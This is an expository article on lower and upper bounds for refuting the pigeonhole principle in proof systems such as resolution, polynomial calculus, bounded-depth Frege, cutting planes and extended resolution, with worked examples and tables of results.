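The equation a₁ + a₂ = 1 means that exactly one of pigeons 1 and 2 is in hole A, which no single clause can express.

The usual measure of difficulty here is degree. The degree of an equation is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, and the degree of a refutation is the highest degree among its lines. The example has degree 2. Razborov (1998) proved that every polynomial calculus refutation of the pigeonhole beliefs with n holes has degree at least n/2 + 1, rounded up, over any field and for any number of pigeons. This bound is 2 for two holes, so no refutation in that case has a lower degree than the example. For a hundred holes, the bound is 51.

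Earlier researchers had proved a bound of order √n for Nullstellensatz, a weaker system in which the whole refutation is a single algebraic identity. Polynomial calculus is harder to analyse because it proceeds line by line, and adding two equations can cancel their high-degree terms, leaving a low-degree equation to continue from.

The degree of a refutation affects how long it takes to find. The standard algorithm works out what follows within a given degree, and its running time grows roughly as the number of variables raised to that degree. With 10,100 variables and degree 51, the search would take far too long to finish.

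### The pigeon dance

For a degree d of at most n/2, Razborov described everything that a reasoner can derive without exceeding degree d, then showed that 1 = 0 is not among the things derived. Bonet and Galesi (2002), in *Degree complexity for a modified pigeonhole principle*, worked through a simplified form of the argument for a variant in which some pigeons may share a hole. For ordinary pigeons, the argument runs as follows.

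Any term that puts two pigeons in one hole, or one pigeon in two holes, equals zero. Each remaining term puts a few pigeons in separate holes. For example, x(1, 4) × x(2, 7) puts pigeon 1 in hole 4 and pigeon 2 in hole 7. We write Qᵢ for 1 − x(i, 1) − … − x(i, n), so the belief about pigeon i is Qᵢ = 0.

Razborov found a second set of building blocks for the polynomials of degree at most d. Each block is a product of some x's and some Q's, and every polynomial of degree at most d is a combination of blocks in exactly one way. The starting equations are blocks that contain a Q. Applying either rule to combinations of blocks with a Q gives another such combination, as long as the degree stays within d. The number 1 is a block with no Q. Since there is only one way to write 1 in terms of blocks, it is not a combination of blocks with a Q, so there is no derivation of 1 = 0 within degree d.

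Choosing the blocks is the hard part. Razborov requires that the seated pigeons be able to "dance", meaning that each pigeon in turn moves once, to an empty hole with a higher number. Suppose there are four holes, with pigeon 1 in hole 1 and pigeon 2 in hole 2. Pigeon 1 can move to hole 3 and pigeon 2 can then move to hole 4, so this seating can dance. If pigeon 1 starts in hole 4, the seating cannot dance, because there is no higher hole for pigeon 1 to move to.

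We can think of a pigeon with a Q as waiting outside in a "hole 0". If every pigeon always moves to the lowest hole available, each block turns into a different ordinary seating, so there are no more blocks than seatings. Razborov also showed that every seating can be built from blocks. To rewrite a seating that cannot dance, we replace x(t, j) with 1 − Qₜ minus the variables for pigeon t's other holes, and repeat. Together these facts give the unique representation used in the argument.

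The dance needs up to two holes per pigeon, one to leave and one to enter, so there are always enough holes if at most n/2 pigeons take part. Pigeons not in the product don't affect the dance, so adding even a million pigeons does not lower the bound.

The theorem depends on holes being allowed to stay empty. If we add the belief that every hole holds exactly one pigeon, we can derive a contradiction in degree 1. Adding the equations for the n + 1 pigeons shows that the variables sum to n + 1, adding those for the holes shows that they sum to n, and subtracting gives 1 = 0. Requiring each pigeon to have only one hole gives no such shortcut, and Mikša and Nordström (2015) proved that the degree stays high even when each pigeon is also limited to a constant number of possible holes.

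### A million pigeons and ten holes

If a million pigeons have to share ten holes, at least one hole must hold 100,000 or more of them. A rough estimate of either number is enough to see that the pigeons can't each have their own hole. Researchers therefore use the weak pigeonhole principle, with m pigeons and n holes, to test how well a proof system handles approximate counting.

Adding pigeons can make the shortest refutation shorter but never longer, because a reasoner can ignore the extra ones. The list for a million pigeons and ten holes has about five trillion beliefs, but any 11 of the pigeons already give a contradiction. The hole-by-hole plan refutes the 561 beliefs about those 11 pigeons in 33,280 steps, which is very short compared with the full list. The useful question is how the length of the shortest refutation grows with the number of holes when the number of pigeons is unlimited.

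Extra pigeons do allow a shorter refutation. Buss and Pitassi found that when m is exponential in √(n log n), some refutation has length only exponential in √(n log n). If we ignore the constants, that is about 2³⁶⁵ lines for 10,000 holes, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the hole-by-hole plan. But in 2001 Raz proved that the refutation never becomes short, however many pigeons are added.

### Why older methods stopped at n² pigeons

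In the previous section's proof of Haken's theorem, a wide clause contains on the order of n² variables. With m pigeons there are mn variables, so a wide clause contains a fraction of order n/m of them. Placing one well-chosen pigeon in a hole therefore removes only about that fraction of the wide clauses. There are only n holes, so we can do this at most n times. The resulting lower bound is exponential in n × n/m, or n²/m, up to constants.

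With 100 holes, n²/m is about 100 for 101 pigeons, 10 for 1,000 pigeons and 1 for 10,000 pigeons, so the bound is trivial for 10,000 or more pigeons. Samuel Buss and György Turán were the first to extend Haken's method, in 1988, and their bounds were useful for up to a constant times n²/log n pigeons.

Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson later found a general relation between the length of a resolution refutation and its width, the number of literals in its widest clause. If a set of beliefs over N variables has a refutation of S lines, it also has one whose width is at most a constant times √(N log S), plus the width of the original beliefs. So if every refutation must be wide, every refutation must also be long, but this bound on length weakens as N grows. They kept N small by letting each pigeon choose from only a constant number of holes. N is then proportional to m and the minimum width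 is proportional to n, so the bound is again exponential in n²/m.

### Raz's theorem and Razborov's improvements

Raz (2001), in *Resolution Lower Bounds for the Weak Pigeonhole Principle*, proved that for some fixed ε greater than 0, every refutation has length at least exponential in n^ε, for any number of pigeons. Raz reads a refutation backwards, as a series of questions about the pigeons' holes. For each pigeon, he counts the holes that the answers have excluded and sets thresholds for that count at regular intervals. The questions can stop early if enough pigeons have passed the same threshold.

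Each milepost requires half as many pigeons as the one before. The last requires only one pigeon with all n of its holes excluded, which contradicts an ordinary pigeon clause. The early mileposts require a huge number of pigeons, each with a few holes excluded. An argument about one pigeon at a time would miss a refutation that makes a little progress on many pigeons.

Raz did not try to optimize the constants. The proof sets ε = 1/100 and assumes for convenience that n^ε is at least 1,000, which requires at least 10³⁰⁰ holes. For 10³⁰⁰ holes, the stated bound is only 2¹⁰, or 1,024 lines. In a later overview, *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds for the Weak Pigeonhole Principle*, Raz gives the exponent as about 1/8.

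Razborov raised the exponent to 1/3 and then extended the result to versions with more beliefs, as the table shows. Each proof length is at least exponential in a constant multiple of the quantity in the third column.

| Result | Extra beliefs | With m pigeons | With any number of pigeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz, 2001 | none | n^ε | n^ε |
| Razborov, 2001 | none | √(n/log m) | n^(1/3) |
| Razborov, 2001 | no pigeon is in two holes | n/(log m)² | n^(1/3) |
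| Razborov, 2004 | no pigeon is in two holes, and no hole is empty | n/(log m)² | n^(1/3) |

Razborov (2001) proved the bound for the plain beliefs in *Improved Resolution Lower Bounds for the Weak Pigeonhole Principle*. The earlier proofs relied on imaginary arrangements in which one pigeon occupies many holes at once, but the extra beliefs in the functional version forbid these arrangements. For that version, Razborov (2001) used an argument from linear algebra instead, in *Resolution Lower Bounds for the Weak Functional Pigeonhole Principle*. The version with no empty holes is called the perfect matching version, because it describes a one-to-one pairing of all the pigeons with all the holes.

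A short argument turns the bound that depends on m into one that does not. Each original belief concerns at most two pigeons, so a refutation with S lines involves at most 2S pigeons. We can drop the other pigeons and set m = 2S. The bound then implies that log S is at least a constant times n/(log S)², so (log S)³ is at least of order n and log S is at least of order n^(1/3).

For a reasoner limited to resolution, this means that adding beliefs about more pigeons makes the inconsistency easier to reach only up to a point. The theorem is still weak for lists of moderate size. If we ignore the constant, an exponent of n^(1/3) gives a lower bound of only about three million lines for 10,000 holes, and the bound doesn't reach 2¹⁰⁰ until there are a million holes. Nobody has closed the gap between the n^(1/3) in Razborov's bound and the √(n log n) in Buss and Pitassi's refutation, and Razborov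 expects this to require new methods.

### How the pseudo-width method works

Width fails as a measure because a clause can be harmlessly wide, containing only a few holes for each of many pigeons. Razborov's pseudo-width instead counts the pigeons for which a clause contains unusually many holes.

The argument is for the functional version, in which each pigeon has exactly one hole. "Pigeon 7 is not in hole 4" therefore means the same as "pigeon 7 is in one of the other holes", so we can rewrite every clause without negations. We then count the holes each clause lists for each pigeon. If a clause lists 930 of 1,000 holes for pigeon 7, putting pigeon 7 in a random hole will probably make the clause true.

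Suppose there are n = 1,000 holes and m = 2²⁰ pigeons (about a million). Each pigeon gets a random threshold: 951 holes with probability 1/2, 901 with probability 1/4, 851 with probability 1/8, and so on in steps of n/log₂ m = 50. In *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas*, Susanna de Rezende and colleagues call a pigeon super-heavy in a clause if its number of holes there is at least its threshold, and heavy if that number is at least the threshold minus one step. A pigeon with 930 holes in a clause is certain to be heavy there and has an even chance of being super-heavy. The pseudo-width of a clause is its number of heavy pigeons.

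Lowering a threshold by one step at most doubles the chance that a given pigeon reaches it. So if a clause has many heavy pigeons, a good share of them are likely to be super-heavy too. The exception is a pigeon with 50 or fewer holes in the clause, which can be heavy but never super-heavy. Its chance of being heavy is at most about four in a million, so with a million pigeons, a clause has on average at most about four heavy pigeons of this kind. Keeping that average so low takes about 20 steps for a million pigeons, and log m enters the bound because the number of steps needed grows with log m.

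Let S be the number of lines in the refutation, and let w₀ be a number we choose. Razborov shows that there is a single choice of thresholds for which every line has either at least w₀ super-heavy pigeons or at most C(w₀ + log S) heavy ones, where C is a constant.

Next, we shorten each line with at least w₀ super-heavy pigeons to a clause about just w₀ of them, and accept that clause as an extra belief. De Rezende and colleagues call these clauses "fake axioms", since nothing in the original beliefs supports them. Adding at most S fake axioms gives us a refutation in which every line has small pseudo-width. We then reach a contradiction by showing that S fake axioms are too few for such a refutation to exist.

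A clause rules out a seating of its heavy pigeons in separate holes if that seating leaves the clause false. The original beliefs rule out none, because seating the pigeons they concern always makes them true. The empty clause has no heavy pigeons and is always false, so it rules out everything. A fake axiom rules out very little, because it is hard to seat w₀ super-heavy pigeons without making it true.

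If each resolution step ruled out only what its premises already ruled out, the fake axioms would together have to rule out everything. But a pigeon can be heavy in a premise and not in the conclusion. To show that the conclusion rules out nothing new, we would then have to check every hole this pigeon could take, and the premises may be true for some of those holes.

Razborov's solution is to count less precisely. For a pigeon with threshold 951, we represent the 1,000 holes by 1,000 vectors in a 74-dimensional space, chosen so that any 74 span the space. If the premises rule out a seating for 74 of the pigeon's possible holes, we treat it as ruled out for all 1,000.

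Suppose pigeon 7 has threshold 951 and is no longer heavy in the conclusion, and each premise has at most 12 heavy pigeons. The conclusion contains at most 900 holes for pigeon 7, and the other heavy pigeons occupy at most 24 more. That leaves at least 76 holes where pigeon 7 can be placed and the conclusion stays false. Because the resolution rule is sound, at least one premise is also false for each of these holes. Since 76 is more than 74, the premises already count as ruling out the seating for every hole.

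A super-heavy pigeon with threshold 951 can leave a fake axiom false in at most 49 holes, which span at most 49 of the 74 dimensions. With the lowest threshold, the holes span at most 949 of 974 dimensions, or about 97.4%. The fraction of the whole space that a fake axiom covers therefore shrinks exponentially with w₀, its number of super-heavy pigeons. For the fake axioms to cover the whole space together, S must be exponential in w₀ times the step size divided by n.

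The argument allows w₀ to be a small constant times the step size, n/log₂ m, which gives the bound exponential in n/(log m)². The only exception is when log S is so large that the pseudo-width isn't small, and in that case the refutation is even longer. For 1,000 holes and a million pigeons, n/(log₂ m)² is 2.5, so the numbers above illustrate the method but give no useful bound.

### What resolution cannot prove about circuits

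The case with very many pigeons matters in complexity theory because it is connected to circuits. A circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that computes a function of its input bits. Many researchers hope to prove that NP lacks small circuits, meaning that for some problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, no circuits of polynomial size give the right answers. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

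Razborov proposed writing statements about circuit size as sets of beliefs. Take a function g of d bits, such as the function that decides whether a d-bit string encodes a satisfiable formula. The variables describe a circuit with at most t gates and the value of each gate on each of the 2^d inputs, and the beliefs state that the circuit computes g. If no circuit of that size computes g, the beliefs are inconsistent, and refuting them proves that any circuit for g needs more than t gates.

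The link to pigeons is a simple construction in which the pigeons are the inputs on which g is true. Suppose each has its own hole among n holes. For each hole, we can build a small test that accepts only the input in that hole. Joining the n tests with "or" gives a circuit that computes g, and the circuit is small if n is small. If the pigeonhole beliefs were true, any function would have a small circuit. A short refutation of "this small circuit computes g" would therefore convert into a short refutation of the pigeonhole beliefs.

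The number of pigeons here can be exponential in d while the number of holes is only polynomial in d, so a bound that holds only up to n² pigeons is not enough. Raz takes t to be a large power of d, such as d^1000. If n is about that large, Razborov's bound is exponential in roughly d^333, while the length of the whole list of beliefs is exponential only in d. Resolution therefore has no refutation whose size is polynomial in the length of the list.

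Raz explains that the plain weak principle is enough if the encoding lets a gate have any number of inputs. If each gate has at most two inputs, the argument needs the perfect matching version, which was one of Razborov's main reasons for studying it. In a footnote to his paper on the functional version, Razborov admits that he had for some time wrongly believed the functional bound would be enough. When he wrote that paper, the result for his own encoding still depended on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

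Raz adds that we learn little about P ≠ NP itself from this. Resolution has no short proofs even of the pigeonhole principle, so its failure here is weak evidence about what stronger proof systems can do. If satisfiability has small circuits, the beliefs are consistent and no proof system can refute them.

### When each pigeon has only a few holes to choose from

Razborov's bounds require each pigeon to have many holes to choose from. If every pigeon has at least δ choices, the perfect matching bound is exponential in δ/(log m)², which is trivial when δ is small. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's method works when each pigeon has a constant number of choices, but only if there are far fewer than n² pigeons. Restricting the choices adds beliefs, so it can only make the refutation easier. Itsykson, Slabodkin and Sokolov (2014), in *Resolution complexity of perfect matching principles for sparse graphs*,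 constructed cases with a constant number of choices in which refuting the perfect matching version still takes length exponential in n.

Razborov had asked whether one technique could handle both few choices and many pigeons. De Rezende and colleagues published such a technique, based on pseudo-width, in 2025. The table lists three of their results, where ε is any small positive number.

| Beliefs | Pigeons | Holes open to each pigeon | Length is at least exponential in |
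|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | n^k, for fixed k | a constant, of order (k/ε)² | n^(1−ε) |
| Perfect matching | slightly more than any fixed power of n | of order (log m)² | nearly n |
| Perfect matching | exponential in n^(1/16) | of order (log m)⁴ | n^(1/8−ε) |

The results for the smaller numbers of pigeons hold for almost every random choice of which holes are open to which pigeons. For the largest number, de Rezende and colleagues need a specially constructed arrangement. The number of holes open to each pigeon has to grow with the number of pigeons. Otherwise, a few pigeons would by chance be limited to the same few holes, and the contradiction would be easy to derive.

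The main difficulty is that Razborov's linear algebra needs each pigeon to have many free holes. If a pigeon has only a few possible holes, the pigeons already seated may have taken all of them. De Rezende and colleagues avoid this by requiring any moderately sized group of pigeons to have almost no overlap in the holes open to them. They also set aside any pigeon left with too few choices after others are seated. Random arrangements with the largest numbers of pigeons don't meet the strict requirement on overlap, though they see no reason why these should be easier.

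### Polynomial calculus with unlimited pigeons

Razborov's 1998 theorem holds for any number of pigeons, but it bounds the degree of a refutation, and a polynomial of high degree can still be short. For example, the product of 51 variables has degree 51 but only one term. A relation similar to Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's lets us infer large size from high degree, but it also stops working once there are more than n² pigeons.

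Researchers usually study proof size in polynomial calculus resolution, which gives the negation of each variable a separate symbol so that it can imitate resolution efficiently. Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Weak Rank Principle* that nobody had proved a size lower bound in this system for the pigeonhole beliefs with more than n² pigeons, although researchers had used pseudo-width to settle the corresponding question for resolution.

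Garlík and colleagues instead proved a bound for a related set of beliefs about matrices. If X is an m × n matrix and Y is an n × m matrix, their product XY has rank at most n, so it cannot equal a matrix A of higher rank. Pigeons and holes can be described this way if X has a 1 in row i and column j when pigeon i is in hole j, and a 0 otherwise, and Y is X with its rows and columns swapped. If every pigeon had a hole to itself, XY would be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m.

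An impossible seating of the pigeons would thus give an impossible solution of the matrix equation, so the matrix beliefs are at least as hard to refute as the pigeonhole beliefs, apart from any length the translation adds. Garlík and colleagues proved that over the field with just 0 and 1, refuting the matrix beliefs takes size exponential in n, however large m is. This doesn't give a bound for the pigeonhole beliefs, which could be easier to refute. The matrix bound still implies that polynomial calculus resolution over this field has no short proofs that NP lacks small circuits, which answers a question Razborov raised in 2015.

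## Which ways of reasoning make the contradiction easy to derive?

The lower bounds so far apply to reasoners whose lines are clauses or polynomial equations. With some other kinds of line, a reasoner can refute the same beliefs in about as many steps as there are beliefs, even for 100 holes. Adding up whole numbers makes the pigeonhole beliefs easy to refute, but they stay hard if the lines are richer than clauses only in nesting "and" and "or" a few levels deep. The results below are about proof size, except where they mention lines, steps or clauses.

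### Nesting "and" and "or"

In a Frege system, a line can be any propositional formula. The rules are the textbook ones, such as deriving Q from P and "if P then Q". A reasoner can express "pigeons 1 and 2 fill holes A and B" as "(1A and 2B) or (1B and 2A)", which no single clause can express. The depth of a formula is its number of alternating layers of "and" and "or", so a clause has depth 1 and this example has depth 2. Bounded-depth Frege limits every line to some fixed depth d.

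Ajtai proved in 1988 that the extra layers are not enough, because for any fixed depth the size of the shortest refutation eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Pitassi, Beame and Impagliazzo (1993), in *Exponential lower bounds for the pigeonhole principle*, recount that Ajtai used nonstandard model theory, a branch of logic. Bellantoni, Pitassi and Urquhart found a more direct proof in 1992, but their bound was barely above polynomial. They showed that polynomial-size refutations need a depth of order log* n, which is at most 5 for n up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

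Pitassi and colleagues, and independently Krajíček, Pudlák and Woods, then proved exponential lower bounds. For some constant c greater than 1, every depth-d refutation has size at least exponential in n^(1/c^d). Atserias, in *Weak Pigeonhole Principles, Circuits for Approximate Counting, and Bounded-Depth Proofs*, calls this the "jewel theorem" of the field. The exponent shrinks so quickly with depth that the bound becomes trivial beyond a depth of about log log n. Buss had already found polynomial-size refutations of depth about log n, so it remained open how large refutations must be at depths between these two.

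Håstad's *On small-depth Frege proofs for PHP* (2024) proved a bound that covers most of that range, up to a depth of order log n / log log n. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) restates it for n holes as a size at least exponential in n^(1/(4d − 2)). Atserias, Galesi and Gavaldà had shown in 2001 that refutations of size exponential in n^(O(1/d)) exist, so the bound has roughly the right form. At depth 10 the exponent is 1/38, whereas the older bound would give 1/1,024 if c were 2. Even the newer bound is informative only for enormous n, since n^(1/38) reaches 10 at 10³⁸ holes.

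### Simplifying a refutation by seating pigeons at random

All the exponential bounds are proved by simplifying a supposed refutation until it clearly cannot work. As in the simplified proof of Haken's theorem, we assign some pigeons to holes to get a smaller problem, but here we assign most of them, and at random. Consider the formula "(pigeon 1 is in hole 1 and pigeon 2 is in hole 2) or (pigeon 3 is in hole 1 and pigeon 4 is in hole 5)". If the random assignment puts pigeon 9 in hole 1, both halves become false, so the whole formula simplifies to false.

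Pitassi and colleagues proved that something similar happens to nearly every "or" of short "ands". After the random seating, the answers to a few questions such as "which hole is pigeon 7 in?" or "which pigeon is in hole 4?" almost always settle whether the formula is true. We can then rewrite the formula as an "and" of short "ors". The result that allows this rewriting is called a switching lemma. If the layer above is also an "and", the two layers merge and the formula loses one level of depth. The rewritten formula agrees with the original only on certain assignments, so the proof must also limit the resulting errors.

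After about d rounds, every line depends on the answers to only a few questions. The contradiction cannot be derived from such lines, because any small group of pigeons can still have separate holes.

The random seating is also why the older bounds stopped at depth log log n. A given pigeon lands in a given hole with probability only about 1/n, and the switching lemma seems to require that each variable be more likely to become true than to stay undecided. Håstad explains that each round must therefore reduce n holes to fewer than √n. Starting from 10¹⁶ holes, five rounds leave about three.

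Håstad avoided this by using a chessboard with an odd number of squares on each side. A pigeon stands on every square of the same colour as the corners and has to fly to a neighbouring square, and no two pigeons may land on the same square. A 3 × 3 board has five pigeons and four holes, and a 101 × 101 board has 5,101 pigeons and 5,100 holes. Each pigeon has at most four choices, so each choice has a probability of about 1/4, and a round no longer has to shrink the problem as much.

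The bound also holds for the ordinary beliefs, because limiting each pigeon's choices can only make the refutation easier. Håstad also showed that, at any fixed depth, a refutation whose lines all have at most polynomial length needs a number of lines nearly exponential in the board's side length.

### Twice as many pigeons

Bounded-depth refutations can be much shorter when there are 2n pigeons for n holes. Paris, Wilkie and Woods showed in 1988 that this weak version of the pigeonhole principle has bounded-depth refutations of quasipolynomial size, such as n^(log n). For 1,024 holes, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

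Atserias outlines the idea, which is to apply the supposed seating of pigeons in holes to itself. The easiest case to start with has n² pigeons and n holes. There are n² ordered pairs of holes, so if every pigeon could have its own hole, every pair of holes could have its own hole as a label. Each pair of labels would then have its own label, standing for a list of four holes, and each pair of those would have a label for a list of eight. After about log₂ n doublings, a single hole would label a list of n holes, which is long enough to describe any set of holes.

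Every set of holes that the formulas can define would then have its own label, which Cantor's diagonal argument rules out. Some hole h would label the set of all holes that do not belong to the set they label, so h would belong to this set exactly when it does not. The proof has quasipolynomial size because reading one entry of a labelled list means considering every chain of about log n intermediate labels, and there are about n^(log n) such chains. If there are only 2n pigeons, we first apply the seating to itself about log n times to get a seating for n² pigeons.

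The table compares the sizes of refutations for the two versions. The results for 2n pigeons come from Atserias.

| What each line may be | n + 1 pigeons | 2n pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| A clause | exponential in n | exponential in n |
| An "or" of "ands" with at most (log n)^0.99 literals each | exponential in a power of n | exponential in a power of n |
| An "or" of "ands" with up to a suitable power of log n literals each | exponential in a power of n | at most quasipolynomial |

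Atserias, Müller and Oliva (2013), in *Lower Bounds for DNF-Refutations of a Relativized Weak Pigeonhole Principle*, called it a notorious open problem whether bounded-depth proofs of polynomial size exist for 2n pigeons and n holes. It seems they should, because bounded-depth formulas of polynomial size can estimate how many variables are true to within 0.1 per cent, which is easily enough to distinguish 2n from n. But nobody knew how to prove that these formulas work without using deeper or much larger formulas. A reasoner can therefore have a concept that would settle the matter and still lack a short proof of its basic properties.

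### Adding up inequalities

Some arithmetic is also too weak to make the contradiction easy to derive. In resolution over parities, each line is an "or" of equations about whether a sum is odd or even. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) proves that this system needs exponentially many lines to derive the contradiction when the beliefs give each pigeon's hole number in binary. Earlier exponential bounds, such as those in *Lower Bounds for Bit Pigeonhole Principles in Bounded-Depth Resolution over Parities* (2025), applied only to derivations of limited depth.

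Cutting planes uses ordinary whole numbers instead. Each variable is 0 or 1, and each clause becomes an inequality. For example, "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. The reasoner may add inequalities together and multiply them by positive numbers. If all the coefficients share a factor, the reasoner may also divide the inequality by it and round the constant to a whole number.

*Cutting Planes and other proof systems* (Hirsch, 2026) gives a complete refutation of the pigeonhole beliefs. With three pigeons and a hole A, the variable a₁ is 1 if pigeon 1 is in A and 0 otherwise.

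1. The hole clauses give a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1 and a₁ + a₃ ≤ 1.
2. Adding them gives 2a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃ ≤ 3.
3. Halving gives a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1.5.
4. The left side is a whole number, so a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≤ 1.

At most one of the three pigeons is in hole A, which would take three clauses to express. For four pigeons, we add "at most one of pigeons 1, 2 and 3", "at most one of pigeons 2, 3 and 4" and "not both pigeon 1 and pigeon 4". Every pigeon appears twice in the sum and the right side is again 3, so halving and rounding down gives "at most one of the four". Repeating this step extends the claim to any number of pigeons.

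Once the reasoner has derived "at most one pigeon" for each of the n holes, adding these inequalities shows that at most n of the variables are true. Adding the pigeon clauses shows that at least n + 1 are true. Together they give n + 1 ≤ n, a contradiction.

The halving step occurs n²(n − 1)/2 times, which is 450 for ten holes and 495,000 for a hundred. This is always fewer than the number of beliefs, whereas the number of steps in the hole-by-hole plan for resolution grows exponentially.

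The rounding is essential because, with two or more holes, the beliefs would be consistent if fractions were allowed. We could put 1/n of each pigeon in each of the n holes. Each pigeon's shares would add up to 1, and any two pigeons would together take up only 2/n of each hole.

Hirsch also shows how to turn any resolution refutation into a cutting planes refutation with only polynomial growth, so any belief set that is easy for resolution is also easy for cutting planes. But other belief sets are hard for cutting planes. The best-known example is a disguised pigeonhole problem about a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. The beliefs are that some m points are all joined to one another, and that m − 1 colours are enough to give joined points different colours. The m points act as the pigeons and the colours as the holes.

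*Further simulations between tropical and linear programming* cites a 1997 theorem of Pudlák that, for a suitable m, any cutting planes refutation of these beliefs has size exponential in roughly the cube root of the number of points. The reasoner can count, but it has no single variable for "the third of the m points is red". It would have to combine the variables for which point is third with the variables for which points are red.

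### Defining new variables

Extended resolution allows this by adding one rule to resolution, due to Tseitin, that lets a reasoner introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for any formula. In the graph example, the reasoner can define "the third of the m points is red" as "some point is both third and red". If it does this for every position and colour, it can derive the ordinary pigeonhole beliefs about the new variables.

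Cook used definitions to refute the pigeonhole beliefs themselves. His refutation removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. Start with n + 1 pigeons in n holes, and remove pigeon n + 1 and hole n. If some other pigeon was in hole n, it moves to the hole that pigeon n + 1 has just left. For each remaining pigeon i and hole j, the new variable y(i, j) is true exactly when

x(i, j) or (x(i, n) and x(n + 1, j)).

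Pigeon i is in hole j after the move if it was already there, or if it was in the removed hole and the removed pigeon was in hole j. Four clauses express the definition:

- not y(i, j), or x(i, j), or x(i, n)
- not y(i, j), or x(i, j), or x(n + 1, j)
- y(i, j), or not x(i, j)
- y(i, j), or not x(i, n), or not x(n + 1, j)

The reasoner next derives the pigeonhole beliefs for the new variables. One of these is that pigeon i still has a hole. If pigeon i was in one of the first n − 1 holes, it is still there. If it was in hole n, then pigeon n + 1 must have been in some other hole j, and pigeon i has moved to j.

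No two pigeons can now share hole j either, because the original beliefs rule out all three ways it could happen. If both were there before the move, they were already sharing it. If one was there and the other moved in, the first was already sharing hole j with pigeon n + 1. If both moved in, they had been sharing hole n.

For three pigeons and two holes, one round is enough. The new variable for pigeon 1 is "1A or (1B and 3A)", and the one for pigeon 2 is "2A or (2B and 3A)". The derived beliefs are those for two pigeons and one hole, and two resolution steps refute them.

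According to Grosof and colleagues, each round takes on the order of n³ clauses, so the whole refutation takes on the order of n⁴. Their own refutation uses Cook's definition and a more compact way of stating "at most one pigeon per hole". It adds only about 5n³/2 clauses, which for a hundred holes is about 2.5 million, or five times the number of original beliefs. It is written in DRAT, a proof format that also permits some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a consistent set inconsistent.

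The abbreviations save an enormous amount of writing. Each new variable stands for a formula containing three variables from the round before, so writing the formulas out in full would triple the number of variable occurrences at each round. A hundred holes require 99 rounds, after which a single variable expands into a formula with about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ occurrences of the original variables.

### Building numbers out of formulas

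Ordinary Frege systems don't allow abbreviations, so Cook's refutation becomes exponentially large when written in one. Cook and Reckhow used the pigeonhole principle to illustrate how much abbreviations seemed to help. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial size proofs of the propositional pigeonhole principle*, then showed that, "contrary to expectations", Frege systems have polynomial-size refutations.

Buss's refutation follows the argument a person would give, which counts the occupied holes as the pigeons are seated one at a time. The first pigeon occupies at least one hole. Each later pigeon adds at least one more, because pigeons cannot share a hole. The n + 1 pigeons therefore occupy at least n + 1 holes, but there are only n.

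The system has no numbers, so Buss represents each count in binary, with one formula for each digit. A formula is true when its digit is 1. The reasoner has to prove the facts about addition and order that the argument uses, for example, that adding a larger number gives a larger sum. Buss shows that these proofs have polynomial size.

The formulas themselves could still become too large. To count the occupied holes, we add the n digits in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on for log₂ n rounds. In ordinary addition, the top digit may depend on carries from every lower digit, so each round lengthens the formulas by a factor that grows with n. Buss notes that the final formulas would have size about n^(log log n), which is slightly more than polynomial.

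The solution is carry-save addition, a technique from circuit design that replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum. To add 3, 5 and 7, write them in binary as 011, 101 and 111. Adding each column without carrying gives 001, which is 1. Recording the carries separately gives 1110, which is 14. These add up to 15, the sum of the original three numbers. Each new digit depends on only three old ones, so each round multiplies the length of the formulas by a constant. Over log n rounds, the formulas therefore grow polynomially.

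Buss estimated a size of order n²⁰, though he did not try to find the best polynomial. Ignoring constants, n²⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ until n reaches 144. Buss's theorem is mainly a result about how proof size grows, whereas cutting planes gives a refutation that a computer can easily write out.

### How much counting does a line need?

Buss's formulas have depth about log n, but depth matters less if "at least k of these are true" is a basic symbol. Atserias and colleagues report that bounded-depth formulas with this symbol give polynomial-size refutations. In *Further simulations between tropical and linear programming* (November 2026), Edward Hirsch and Dmitrii Sluch measured more precisely how much counting is necessary. They introduced threshold resolution, in which every line has the form "at least s of these literals are true". A clause is the case s = 1. Limiting s limits how far the reasoner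 can count within a line.

With no limit, the refutation is short. For three pigeons and two holes, it runs as follows.

1. The three pigeon clauses together give "at least 3 of the six placements are true".
2. At most one pigeon is in hole A, so at least 2 of "1 is not in A", "2 is not in A" and "3 is not in A" are true. Adding these to the list gives "at least 5 of nine literals are true".
3. The list now contains both "1 is in A" and "1 is not in A", exactly one of which is true, and likewise for pigeons 2 and 3. Removing these three pairs leaves "at least 2 of 1B, 2B and 3B are true".
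4. Doing the same for hole B leaves "at least 1 of no literals is true", which is a contradiction.

In general, each hole removes one from the count, so the count falls from n + 1 to 1 after n holes. The refutation has on the order of n³ lines, and s never exceeds 2n + 1.

| Largest s allowed | Smallest refutation for n + 1 pigeons |
|---|---|
| any fixed number | exponential in n |
| a small constant times n / log n | exponential in n |
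| 2n + 1 | polynomial in n |

The first row holds because threshold resolution with any fixed limit on s is no stronger than resolution, up to polynomial factors. For example, a reasoner who can express "at least 5 of these" but nothing higher gains very little. The second row follows from Haken's theorem. Hirsch and Sluch convert a refutation with limit k on s into a resolution refutation, which multiplies its size by roughly N^(2k), where N is the number of variables. By Haken's theorem, the resulting refutation is exponentially large. If k is a small enough multiple of n / log n, the conversion can't account for all of that size, so the original refutation must also be exponentially large. These results leave open the case where the limit on s is above n / log n but below 2n + 1.

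### What makes the contradiction obvious

People find the pigeonhole contradiction obvious because they have the concept of number. They can express "there are more pigeons than holes" in one line, and they already know the facts about numbers needed to derive a contradiction from it. Cutting planes and Buss's formulas give a reasoner the same concept, which makes the refutation short. So the difficulty of refuting the pigeonhole beliefs in resolution and bounded-depth Frege comes from the limits of those proof systems.

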